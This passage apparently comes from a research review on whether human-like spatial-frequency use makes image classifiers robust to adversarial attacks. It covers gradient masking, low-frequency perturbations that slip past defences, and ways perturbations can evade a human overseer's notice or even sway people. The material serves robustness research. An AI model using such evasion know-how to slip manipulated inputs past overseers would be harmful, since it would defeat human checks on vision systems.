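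The pattern also appeared in networks that were not trained on brain data. The researchers compared six ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with seven that had undergone adversarial training and two trained to tolerate corruptions such as noise and fog. The perturbations that caused errors in the robust networks had more of their power at low frequencies, and the larger the perturbation a network could withstand, the lower those frequencies tended to be.

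Li and colleagues also imposed the preference directly, by training a ResNet-18 with a fixed Gaussian blur in front of it. The blur had a σ of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude of gratings at about 4 cycles per image in such small pictures. The network still classified about 90 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and it withstood larger perturbations than the ordinary networks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but a blur also weakens the fine part of any perturbation before the network receives it, so the result does not show that the network itself learned more robust features.

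The link between a preference for low frequencies and robustness was weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features of larger images are not entirely low-frequency, and conclude that researchers need something better than a preference for low frequencies.

The gains from brain data were also small by the field's usual standards. The smallest perturbation that fooled the mouse-guided network averaged 3.09/255, with a standard deviation of 1.61/255. The usual limit for tests on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about three standard deviations above that average, so an attacker with that limit would succeed on nearly every picture.

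### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes networks far more robust than training on brain data does, and it also makes them more human-like in some ways. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 17 model-vs-human datasets. The table shows both versions of two of these networks, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, XCiT-S12. The adversarial training used perturbations of up to 4/255 in the l-infinity norm.

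| | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | XCiT-S12, ordinary | XCiT-S12, adversarial | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.8% | 63.9% | 82.0% | 72.3% | – |
| Answers by shape when texture conflicts | 17.4% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| Error consistency with people | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | – |
| Accuracy at reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
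| Accuracy on low-pass pictures | 39.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 39.8% | 56.1% |

Shape answers and error consistency both moved towards the human values, but accuracy at reduced contrast fell from well above the human level to well below it.

Gavrikov and colleagues propose that spatial frequency may explain the rise in shape answers. Texture is largely fine detail, which an attacker can change without altering the picture much. A network trained on attacked pictures would learn to rely less on high frequencies and more on coarse structure, which carries shape. They acknowledge that this does not explain all their results. For example, adversarial training helped convolutional networks recognise pictures repainted in the style of an artwork, but made transformers worse at it.

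The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. A network that had learned to recognise objects by their coarse structure should do better on low-pass pictures, which contain little else. The ResNet-50 did no better, and the transformer did worse. Perhaps adversarial training teaches a network to ignore some fine detail without teaching it to make better use of the rest. Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training also widens the network's channel, making it less like the human one.

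Individual units inside networks provide further correlational evidence. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports tests with small grating patches in ten orientations and ten spatial frequencies. The spatial frequencies that units preferred were closer to those preferred by neurons in monkey V1 in robust networks than in non-robust ones.

### Networks guided by the human brain

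In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used human brain scans instead of animal recordings. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify pictures while reproducing the brain's response to each one. Nobody can scan a person looking at all of ImageNet, so they first trained a program to predict the responses of a brain region and used its predictions instead.

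Each of the seven networks had a different brain region as its guide. The regions run along the ventral visual stream, the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects, from V1 to a late region called TO (temporal-occipital). Later regions gave more robustness. The V1 and V2 networks were about equally robust, the V4 network was better, and the TO network was best. This order held for several kinds of attack. Control networks that received random signals, or responses to the wrong pictures, did not improve, so the benefit depended on real information about how the brain represents each picture.

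Frequency use might explain the guided networks' robustness in two ways. The networks might have learned to rely on the lowest frequencies, as the mouse-guided network did, or on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image that people need for recognition. Earlier blur experiments could not distinguish between these explanations because a mild blur leaves part of the human band intact. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes a test of both.

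The researchers estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the perturbations that fooled it:

1. They attacked pictures that the network classified correctly, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, and kept the perturbations τ that succeeded.
2. They computed the power of each perturbation at each frequency (u, v), averaged over the three colour channels:

$$P(u,v) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\left|\mathcal{F}(\tau_c)(u,v)\right|^2$$

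3. They worked out the share of the total power that fell in each octave.
4. They subtracted the share for an ordinary network.

An attacker who can alter an image only by a limited amount should concentrate the perturbation where the network is most sensitive, so a larger share of its power in a frequency band suggests that the network relies more on that band. The researchers compared changes in this share with gains in robustness across ten networks, seven guided and three controls. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is negative when networks that rely more on a band tend to gain less robustness.

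| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The 0.98 correlation may be weaker support for the human band than it appears, for two reasons. The measure gives shares of a fixed total, so if the top octave's share falls, the share of at least one other octave must rise, even if the network's use of the other octaves stays the same. Perturbations are also only an indirect guide to the frequencies a network uses for its ordinary answers. The correlations therefore show that attacks on more robust networks look different, but they don't explain why.

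### Steering a network towards a band

To find out whether frequency use causes robustness, the researchers trained new ResNet-18 networks to favour particular bands, without any brain data. They altered some of the training pictures by phase scrambling, which leaves every grating in a picture at its original strength but shifts the gratings sideways by random amounts. Gratings form edges and outlines only when they line up, so scrambling a band destroys the information in it. The new phase of each grating was

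$$\phi' = \angle\left(M\,e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

where φ is the original phase, φ_r a random one and ∠ the angle of a complex number. The mask M is 1 for frequencies that stay intact, 0 for frequencies that become fully random and in between for partial scrambling.

A network learns more from this than from filtering, because the unwanted frequencies are still present but misleading, so training pushes the network to ignore them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with filters, the shifts in frequency reliance were less precise and robustness did not improve.

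In most conditions, they scrambled 30 per cent of the training pictures for a weak bias and 50 per cent for a strong one. They trained five networks from different random starting points for each condition and tested them on unscrambled pictures from 50 ImageNet categories. They attacked the networks using projected gradient descent, with attack size limits from 1/255 to 7/255, and measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size.

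| Frequencies left intact in the altered pictures | Robustness relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band only | Lower, and lower still with a strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that survive a blur with σ = 1.5 pixels | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that survive blurs of various strengths | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human band in some pictures, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
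| Everything except the human band | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 | Lower by a larger amount |

Training towards the human band therefore had the opposite effect from the one the correlation of 0.98 suggests. Adding the lowest frequencies did not fix this, although that combination came closest to the frequency profile of the brain-guided networks. The last two rows suggest that a network needs some information from the human band to remain robust, but needs the lowest frequencies more.

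Scrambled training pictures alone do not seem to explain the fall in robustness. Keeping only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image destroys much more of a picture than keeping the human band does, yet it did not lower robustness. Training towards the human band may have made the networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. The robustness score is not adjusted for that, so it could account for part of the fall.

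The paper's formula for the human-band mask puts the centre at log₂ f = 4.5, which would be 22.6 cycles per image. The human channel is centred at 39.6, because Subramanian and colleagues counted their octaves from 1.75 cycles per image. If the networks had trained with a mask at 22.6, the experiment would have tested the wrong band. However, the perturbation spectra showed increased reliance in the intended range, so the formula probably has a notation error.

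In a separate comparison that used the same training recipe as the brain-guided networks, the researchers measured how far each network had moved towards low frequencies. A network trained to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image had moved about twice as far as the brain-guided ones but was no more robust than any of them. A network trained with masks based on blurs of various strengths had moved up to four times as far and was about as robust as the network guided by LO, a fairly late brain region. The researchers emphasise how little robustness these large shifts produced, which is a good argument that brain guidance does not work through frequency use. Still, one version of the frequency bias did about as well as guidance from a fairly late brain region, which matters to a developer who only wants a more robust network.

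Lu and colleagues report that networks trained on their developmental visual diet were also more resistant to adversarial attacks. That training changed contrast and colour as well as blur, so the result does not show that spatial frequency alone made the networks more resistant.

### Where to look and what to look for

The steered networks may have learned to use the same frequencies as people without learning to use the same features within them. In a photograph of a dog, the human band contains both the outline of the ears and patches of fur, so a network can rely on that band while using the fur.

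The researchers tested this idea by comparing the networks with brain scans of one person who had viewed 1,000 photographs. For every pair of photographs, they measured how different the brain's two responses were, and did the same for each network's internal features. The similarity score was the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. A high score means photographs that produce similar brain responses also produce similar features in the network.

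Most of the steered networks were about as similar to brain areas V1, V4 and TO as ordinary networks were. The strongest bias based on various blurs raised similarity to V1 and V4 a little, but it remained far below that of the brain-guided networks. Human-like frequency use thus seems to be a by-product of learning to represent pictures as the brain does, and imposing it on a network does not reproduce the rest of that representation.

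The researchers suggest that robustness depends instead on how a network arranges its categories. If all pictures of dogs lie close together in its internal features and far from all those of cats, a small perturbation cannot make the network mistake a dog for a cat. The earlier brain-guided networks fit this explanation, since Shao and colleagues found that their output changed more gradually than that of ordinary networks when a picture was altered slightly. But the steering experiment did not test the explanation directly.

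The study also changed frequency use only through the training pictures, which the researchers name as a limitation. The brain contains neurons with many frequency preferences, even within one small region, and some of these may come from the structure of the visual system rather than from experience. A network with such a structure built in might benefit where theirs did not.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

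Building frequency preferences into a network's structure makes its robustness harder to measure. Projected gradient descent finds a perturbation by repeatedly calculating which small change to the picture would increase the network's error most:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\left[x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x', y)\right)\right]$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π brings the picture back within the allowed limit. If the gradient is missing, random or close to zero, the attack lacks a useful direction and fails even though a damaging perturbation exists. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a fragile network appear robust.

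Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They also developed ways around it. For instance, when a network adds random noise to its calculations, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that masking is often the main source of apparent robustness in noisy networks, and that the usual list of five warning signs misses some cases of it.

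Masking can occur without noise or any break in the calculation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a smooth, fully differentiable stage placed in front of an ordinary classifier. A 50-step gradient attack lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, but an attack that worked around the masking succeeded almost every time. A frequency-matching filter is also a stage in front of the classifier, so it could also mask gradients. The steering experiment avoided this problem by changing only the training pictures. Li and colleagues used a blur that lets gradients through, and they combined several attacks. Even so, according to the steering paper, such a layer makes it hard to tell better vision from altered gradients.

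The best-known network with a brain-like first stage is VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its first stage uses fixed filters that each respond to a small patch of grating. The filters' orientations, sizes and spatial frequencies follow measurements of monkey V1. The stage then adds noise that grows with response strength, as in real neurons.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the original tests used attacks a sixteenth of the standard size. They put the same first stage on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255. Their gradient attack averaged ten gradients at each step to cope with the noise. They also used the standard attack package AutoAttack, in its version for networks with random noise.

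| Network | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Under gradient attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters with brain-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet filters with uniform noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary filters, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Robustness is judged by a network's worst result, and the V1 network's lowest accuracy under attack was 9.5 per cent, about what guessing among ten categories would give. Under AutoAttack alone, it would have seemed as robust as the adversarially trained network. Without the noise, its filters gave almost no protection, although they are built with a primate's spatial frequency preferences. Wavelet filters, which are derived mathematically and not from monkey data, protected the network better. Su and Kempe consider the V1 network's remaining robustness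 small but real.

### Human-likeness and robustness across many models

If human-like vision generally protected models, more human-like models should be more robust, whatever made them human-like. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this pattern in 144 models from Brain-Score, a public library that rates vision models by how closely they resemble brains and behaviour. Each model had scores on 105 benchmarks, which they sorted into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal responses with brain recordings, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its accuracy, mostly on altered pictures. They attacked every model with AutoAttack at three l-infinity limits.

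| Average score on | Variance explained at 0.25/255 | At 0.5/255 | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural benchmarks | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural benchmarks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Average behavioural similarity explained at most 6 per cent of the differences in robustness, and that was under the weakest attack. At 1/255, none of the three averages had a statistically significant relationship with robustness. The behavioural benchmarks include error consistency on the model-vs-human datasets. Under the two stronger attacks, more robust models scored lower on many of the behavioural benchmarks.

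Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was similarity to the responses of V2, the next visual area after V1, to natural textures. Scores on tests of whether a model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict also stayed positively correlated with robustness. Brain-Score contains three benchmarks that compare a model's spatial-frequency tuning with that of V1, but Hoak and colleagues do not list them among the best predictors. Testing 105 benchmarks against three attack sizes gives 315 correlations, and about 16 of these would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance alone. The shape result is more credible than most because it agrees with the findings of Gavrikov and colleagues.

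The sample leaves out all seven VOneNet models in the library because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Hoak and colleagues attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier reports may have overestimated the robustness of these models. Excluding them was sensible, but the study's results therefore don't cover the models with the most explicitly brain-like first stage.

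The relationship is also weak in the other direction. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made from its own disagreements. This result is less bad than it sounds, because when two classifiers always disagree and people must pick one of their two labels, the pair's average has to be 50 per cent.

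The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these models were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent agreement between people. Even robust models therefore sometimes give answers that an overseer would not expect from looking at the picture herself.

### Larger attacks and newer models

Hoak and colleagues chose very small perturbations so that most models would keep some accuracy and could be told apart. Their largest was 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. A property that helps a model survive a change of 0.25/255 may be useless at 4/255, and the shrinking percentages in their table suggest this. The steering experiment included attacks of up to 7/255, but only with projected gradient descent, so a stronger attack might reduce the modest low-frequency gain.

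Most of the experiments that changed frequency use also relied on small convolutional networks. The steering results all come from ResNet-18, and the V1 filters replaced the first layer of a network with only three convolutional layers. Vision transformers and much larger networks could respond differently. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Reznik and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-101 at 42.2 per cent accuracy and a large transformer, Swin-L, at 62.3 per cent. This 20-point gap shows how much results can differ between kinds of network, although these two differ in size and training as well as design.

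None of these experiments combined a frequency bias with adversarial training, the strongest defence, so it is unknown whether the bias would add anything to it. The experiments also did not include attacks on the blurred OpenCLIP model, whose errors came closest to people's in Wolff and colleagues' comparison.

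## Does the weakness move to other frequencies, and can people see it there?

After some frequencies are removed from a model's input, an attacker can still use the rest, and in most experiments such attacks worked. Shifting attacks to other frequencies could still help an overseer, because people see some frequencies much better than others. A perturbation limited to the frequencies people see well may have to be more visible to do the same damage. But coarse changes are hard to see in photographs, and perturbations made for machines can also influence people slightly.

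### Why a filter alone may only move the weakness

Suppose f is the margin by which a model prefers the correct label to the best wrong one, and a linear filter H changes the picture x before the model receives it. For a small perturbation δ, the new margin is

$$f(H(x+\delta)) \approx f(Hx) + (H^{\top} g)^{\top}\delta$$

where g is the gradient of f at the filtered picture. With an l2 limit of ε, the most damaging perturbation points directly against Hᵀg, and it lowers the margin by

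$$\epsilon\,\|H^{\top} g\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2\,|g_k|^2}$$

Here h_k is the factor by which the filter multiplies grating k, and g_k is the gradient's component at that frequency. At frequencies the filter removes, h_k is 0 and the attacker gains nothing. But ε limits the perturbation as a whole, so the attacker can put all of it into the frequencies that the filter lets through.

Suppose a model has only two bands, a margin of 2.5, and a gradient with strength 3 in the low band and 4 in the high band. If ε is 1, the worst perturbation puts 0.6 into the low band and 0.8 into the high band. This lowers the margin by √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than enough to change the answer. A filter then removes the high band completely.

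| Situation | Fall in margin when ε = 1 | Smallest perturbation that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 0.50 |
| Filter, old perturbation | 1.8 | 1.39 |
| Filter, new perturbation | 3 | 0.83 |
| Filter and retraining, low-band gradient rises to 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Filter and retraining, low-band gradient rises to 6 | 6 | 0.42 |

Testing the filter with the old perturbation overestimates the protection. The model now withstands that perturbation, but a recomputed one still changes its answer if it is two-thirds larger than the original. Retraining can remove even this gain, because a model retrained without fine detail may learn to respond more strongly to the remaining coarse structure, which increases its gradient in the low band. The protection remains if the margin grows by the same proportion, so the outcome depends on the ratio of margin to gradient.

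The derivation therefore allows the weakness to move but does not require it. It also holds only for small perturbations, and the gradient at the filtered picture may differ from the gradient at the original. How much a filter helps depends mostly on which frequencies the model was sensitive to before filtering. In a 224-pixel picture, only about 5 per cent of gratings lie below 28 cycles per image. If a model were equally sensitive to every grating, removing the other 95 per cent would cut the worst fall in the margin to √0.05, or about 22 per cent, of its former size.

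### Attacks that use only coarse patterns

Real networks are more sensitive to some gratings than to others. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked a ResNet-50 with perturbations built only from coarse patterns.

| Highest frequency in each direction (cycles per image) | Adjustable values | Success | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3/255 |
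| 14 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1/255 |
| 7 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2/255 |
| 3.5 | 147 | 56% | 3.2/255 |

The attack still succeeded on every picture with 1/64 of the adjustable values, and its perturbations were only 1.6 times as large. If the network had been equally sensitive to all frequencies, they would have needed to be about 8 times as large (the square root of 64). Much of the network's weakness was therefore already at low frequencies, where a low-pass filter offers no protection. The blur that brought OpenCLIP's errors closest to people's would also let most of such a perturbation through.

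Guo and colleagues also tested two defences that alter a picture before the classifier receives it: JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. They used an attack that tries many altered pictures and needs no access to the model's weights. The ordinary version made no progress against either defence, but a version restricted to low frequencies got past both without using information about which defence was in place.

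*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet pictures. Each defence altered the picture, for example by smoothing or resizing it, and passed it to an adversarially trained network. Low-frequency perturbations of up to 16/255 fooled the defended models about as often as they fooled an undefended one. The winning defence cleaned the picture with a trained denoiser, but the attack succeeded as often with the denoiser as without it.

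Restricting an attack to low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended models, and restricting it to middle, high or random frequencies generally made it less effective. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences had reduced the weakness mainly outside the low frequencies. But their main "low" range kept 128 of 299 frequency steps in each direction, up to about 64 cycles per image, so it contained the whole band that people need for recognition.

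The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10's much smaller images. Against an adversarially trained network, an unrestricted attack succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell steadily as the researchers removed high frequencies from the attack, reaching 26.5 per cent when only frequencies up to about 2 cycles per image remained.

### Protection against noise, losses in fog

A shift towards low frequencies also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking the model. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of network in several ways and tested each version on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Noise and blur mostly change a picture's fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mostly change its coarse structure.

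| Training | Unaltered | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 70% | 73% | 90% | 82% |
| With added noise | 94% | 92% | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 82% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| With a low-pass filter in front | 92% | 75% | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| With varied transformations | 97% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 95% |

All three methods that push a network towards low frequencies raised its accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it in fog and at low contrast. On ImageNet, a low-pass filter with a cut-off of about 22 cycles per image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57 to 40 per cent in fog and from 44 to 35 per cent at reduced contrast. The same filter raised accuracy on pictures seen through frosted glass from 42 to 60 per cent. The best-matching blur for OpenCLIP halves a grating's amplitude at a frequency close to this cut-off, so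 a developer who adds such a blur should test the model in fog.

To find the frequencies at which each network was weak, Yin and colleagues added one grating at a time to the pictures. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to gratings at every frequency except the lowest. Adversarial training and training with noise greatly reduced sensitivity to high frequencies but increased sensitivity to the lowest. In a test with noise limited to those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

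However, training on noise with the same spectrum as a corruption does not guarantee protection against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's strength at each frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency gratings, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. They attribute the drop to photographs having most of their content at low frequencies, which makes it much easier for a network to learn to ignore fine detail than coarse structure.

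The last row of the table shows that the trade-off is avoidable for natural corruptions. The researchers trained the network in that row on a varied mixture of transformations, leaving out those that changed brightness and contrast, and it did better than the ordinary network on all four corruptions. A developer who only wants a model to cope with bad weather and noisy cameras therefore has a better option than frequency matching. Varied transformations don't give the same assurance against an attacker, who can search for whatever weakness remains.

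### Why the result depends on the pictures

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. When the network had learned only from pictures without frequencies above 6 cycles per image, the perturbations were mostly at low frequencies, as the derivation predicts.

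The researchers also tried a gentler constraint, which leaves the pictures sharp but penalises a network if its output changes when part of the spectrum is missing:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\|f(x) - f(x^{\text{low}})\|^2 + \lambda_2\|f(x) - f(x^{\text{high}})\|^2$$

In this formula, f(x) is the network's scores for all the labels, L_class is the ordinary training loss, and x^low and x^high are low-pass and high-pass versions of the picture. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each version counts. The table gives the networks' best accuracy under a gradient attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.03, about 8/255.

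| Pictures | Low or high frequencies alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten broad ImageNet categories | 0% | 36% |

The constraint on low frequencies worked for house numbers, whose useful information is mostly coarse, but failed completely on the other two sets. The ordinary house-number network was already insensitive to fine detail, so an attacker had little to exploit. On CIFAR-10, the constrained network could give the same answer when fine detail was removed and still be misled by fine detail that an attacker added. When Bernhard and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy under attack rose to 11 per cent at best.

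Combining these constraints with adversarial training did help. This complements *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, where the networks had a frequency bias but no adversarial training. On house numbers, accuracy under attack rose from 54 to 66 per cent with almost no loss on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 55 to 60 per cent with no loss, but this gain came from constraining the high frequencies. The researchers suggest that adversarial training had already pushed the network towards low frequencies, leaving more to gain at high ones. A stronger attack might shrink these gains.

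Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) go further in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that adversarial perturbations are not inherently high-frequency. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. For normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, these were the high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. For ImageNet networks, they were in the low to middle range even before adversarial training. They think researchers who worked mainly with CIFAR-10 mistook a property of that dataset for a property of all adversarial perturbations.

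To test how much the networks needed coarse structure, Maiya and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training pictures and then tested the networks on unfiltered ones. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by about 35 on ImageNet. They also restricted the perturbations in adversarial training to one frequency band at a time. Each network became robust mainly in the band it had trained on, although training on middle and high frequencies protected a wider range than training on low ones.

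*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also finds that the pictures matter, but so do the frequencies the model relies on. The second finding is more useful for frequency matching, since a developer usually cannot change the pictures. It also fits Bernhard and colleagues' result, in which the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures were the same and only the network's training differed.

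### Newer models

These experiments used networks and defences from 2021 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. However, low-frequency attacks still work against some newer models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports attacks on vision-language models with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79 per cent of 400 samples, and attacks on high frequencies or on the whole spectrum were also highly effective. Removing either the low or the high frequencies from a picture also caused failures, so these models relied on both.

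Attackers also have several ways to produce low-frequency perturbations without choosing a band in advance. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes perturbations made through an image generator's compressed representation of a picture, which concentrate their power near the lowest frequencies far more than perturbations computed directly on pixels do. *Frame the adversary* (2026) reports that perturbations are more effective, and transfer better to other models, when they follow the frequencies models are sensitive to. If so, frequency matching would change which perturbations work best but would not necessarily make them weaker. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to try low-frequency attacks on a current defence, so the old finding that defences neglect low frequencies may no longer hold.

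### Why a moved weakness may be easier to see

The usual limits on a perturbation treat all frequencies alike, but people see some frequencies better than others. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) argues that a model which relies less on high frequencies should force attackers to distort the picture more. The supporting proof gives only a minimum for the total change in pixel values. An overseer cares about how visible the change is, which requires a limit that takes eyesight into account.

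Let S_k be a person's sensitivity to grating k, as in the contrast sensitivity function, and let the attacker keep the visibility of the perturbation, √(Σ S_k²|δ_k|²), below a limit τ. The largest fall in the margin is then

$$\tau\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{h_k\,|g_k|}{S_k}\right)^2}$$

An attacker now gains most at frequencies where the model is sensitive and people are not. Suppose human sensitivity, S, is 4 in the low band of the earlier example and 1 in the high band.

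| Model | Fall in margin at equal size (ε = 1) | Fall in margin at equal visibility (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 4.07 |
| Filter | 3 | 0.75 |
| Filter and retraining, low-band gradient rises to 5 | 5 | 1.25 |

The retrained model is exactly as weak as the original by standard robustness scores, but an attacker has to make the perturbation about 3.3 times as visible to do the same damage. So a weakness that only moves to other frequencies can still become harder to exploit unnoticed, and those scores would not show this.

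The assumption about sensitivity is reasonable for small pictures. In a picture 3 degrees wide, 7 to 14 cycles per image is about 2 to 5 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. A single grating with an amplitude of 4/255 on a mid-grey background has a contrast of about 0.03. A person would see it easily at a frequency where their sensitivity was 200, but couldn't see it where their sensitivity was below 32. If the picture filled 39 degrees, the same coarse patterns would be at 0.2 to 0.4 cycles per degree, where people are less sensitive. An overseer who enlarges a picture to inspect it may therefore find a coarse perturbation harder to see.

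Tests with photographs partly support the argument. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes perturbations limited in each frequency band to an estimate of the smallest difference people notice. Low-frequency perturbations mostly appeared as patches of colour, while middle- and high-frequency ones looked like faint textures and were harder to see. At about the same visibility, perturbations tuned this way fooled networks about 10 per cent more often than ordinary ones. Some of an attacker's advantage thus comes from frequencies that people see poorly, and frequency matching might remove that part.

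Researchers disagree about whether low-frequency perturbations are visible. Sharma and colleagues found that theirs were, although a standing woman was still recognizable as one. Maiya and colleagues say that theirs were imperceptible on larger pictures. The two groups limited perturbation size to 16/255 and 4/255 respectively, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Neither group tested visibility with observers, and both defined "low" broadly enough to include much of the frequency band people use for recognition.

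Large changes are easy to see. Yin and colleagues lowered a network's accuracy on ImageNet to below 10 per cent by adding a single grating with an l2 norm of 24 at certain frequencies. The grating's brightness would rise and fall by about 39 of the 255 steps in each colour channel. An overseer would notice the pattern, and would also know the right answer because people could still recognise the objects.

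Even when an overseer notices a change in an image, they may have no reason to suspect an attack. Regular stripes or static on a photograph look suspicious, but a soft patch of colour or a slight loss of contrast could be fog, a shadow or a dirty lens.

### Perturbations that sway people

A visible perturbation could also mislead the overseer. If frequency matching makes a model's vision more like people's, an attack that works on the model may work on people too.

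In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tried to produce such attacks. They computed perturbations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They also gave the networks a first stage that imitated the eye by blurring each picture more towards its edges, so that the perturbations would not depend on detail people cannot see. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then flashes of noise, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

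The perturbations were large enough to notice, at 32/255. In one condition, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and frequencies the same but broke its connection with the picture. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, so the added clutter alone did not cause the errors. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance in all three pairs of categories.

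People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may protect people who have time to use them. This is more reassuring for overseers who can study each picture than for those who have to check many quickly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that some of the effect remains when people have no time limit. They first report an experiment with the same design and number of participants as the earlier one, probably using the same data. Upright perturbations raised the error rate in that experiment by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). When about 50 other people sorted cats and dogs with no time limit, they were wrong on 13.5 per cent of the pictures with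 upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent of those with flipped ones. The researchers accept that the perturbations may simply have covered useful parts of the picture.

Further experiments therefore let people compare two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. For instance, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different label. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat. When the same two pictures appeared with the question about the other label, people's choices changed, so they were not just picking the more distorted version.

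With perturbations of 2/255, people made the choice that the perturbation favoured 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations made that choice 85.3 per cent of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation, up to the largest tested, 16/255. Even at that size, people made relatively few errors when they had only to name what a picture showed.

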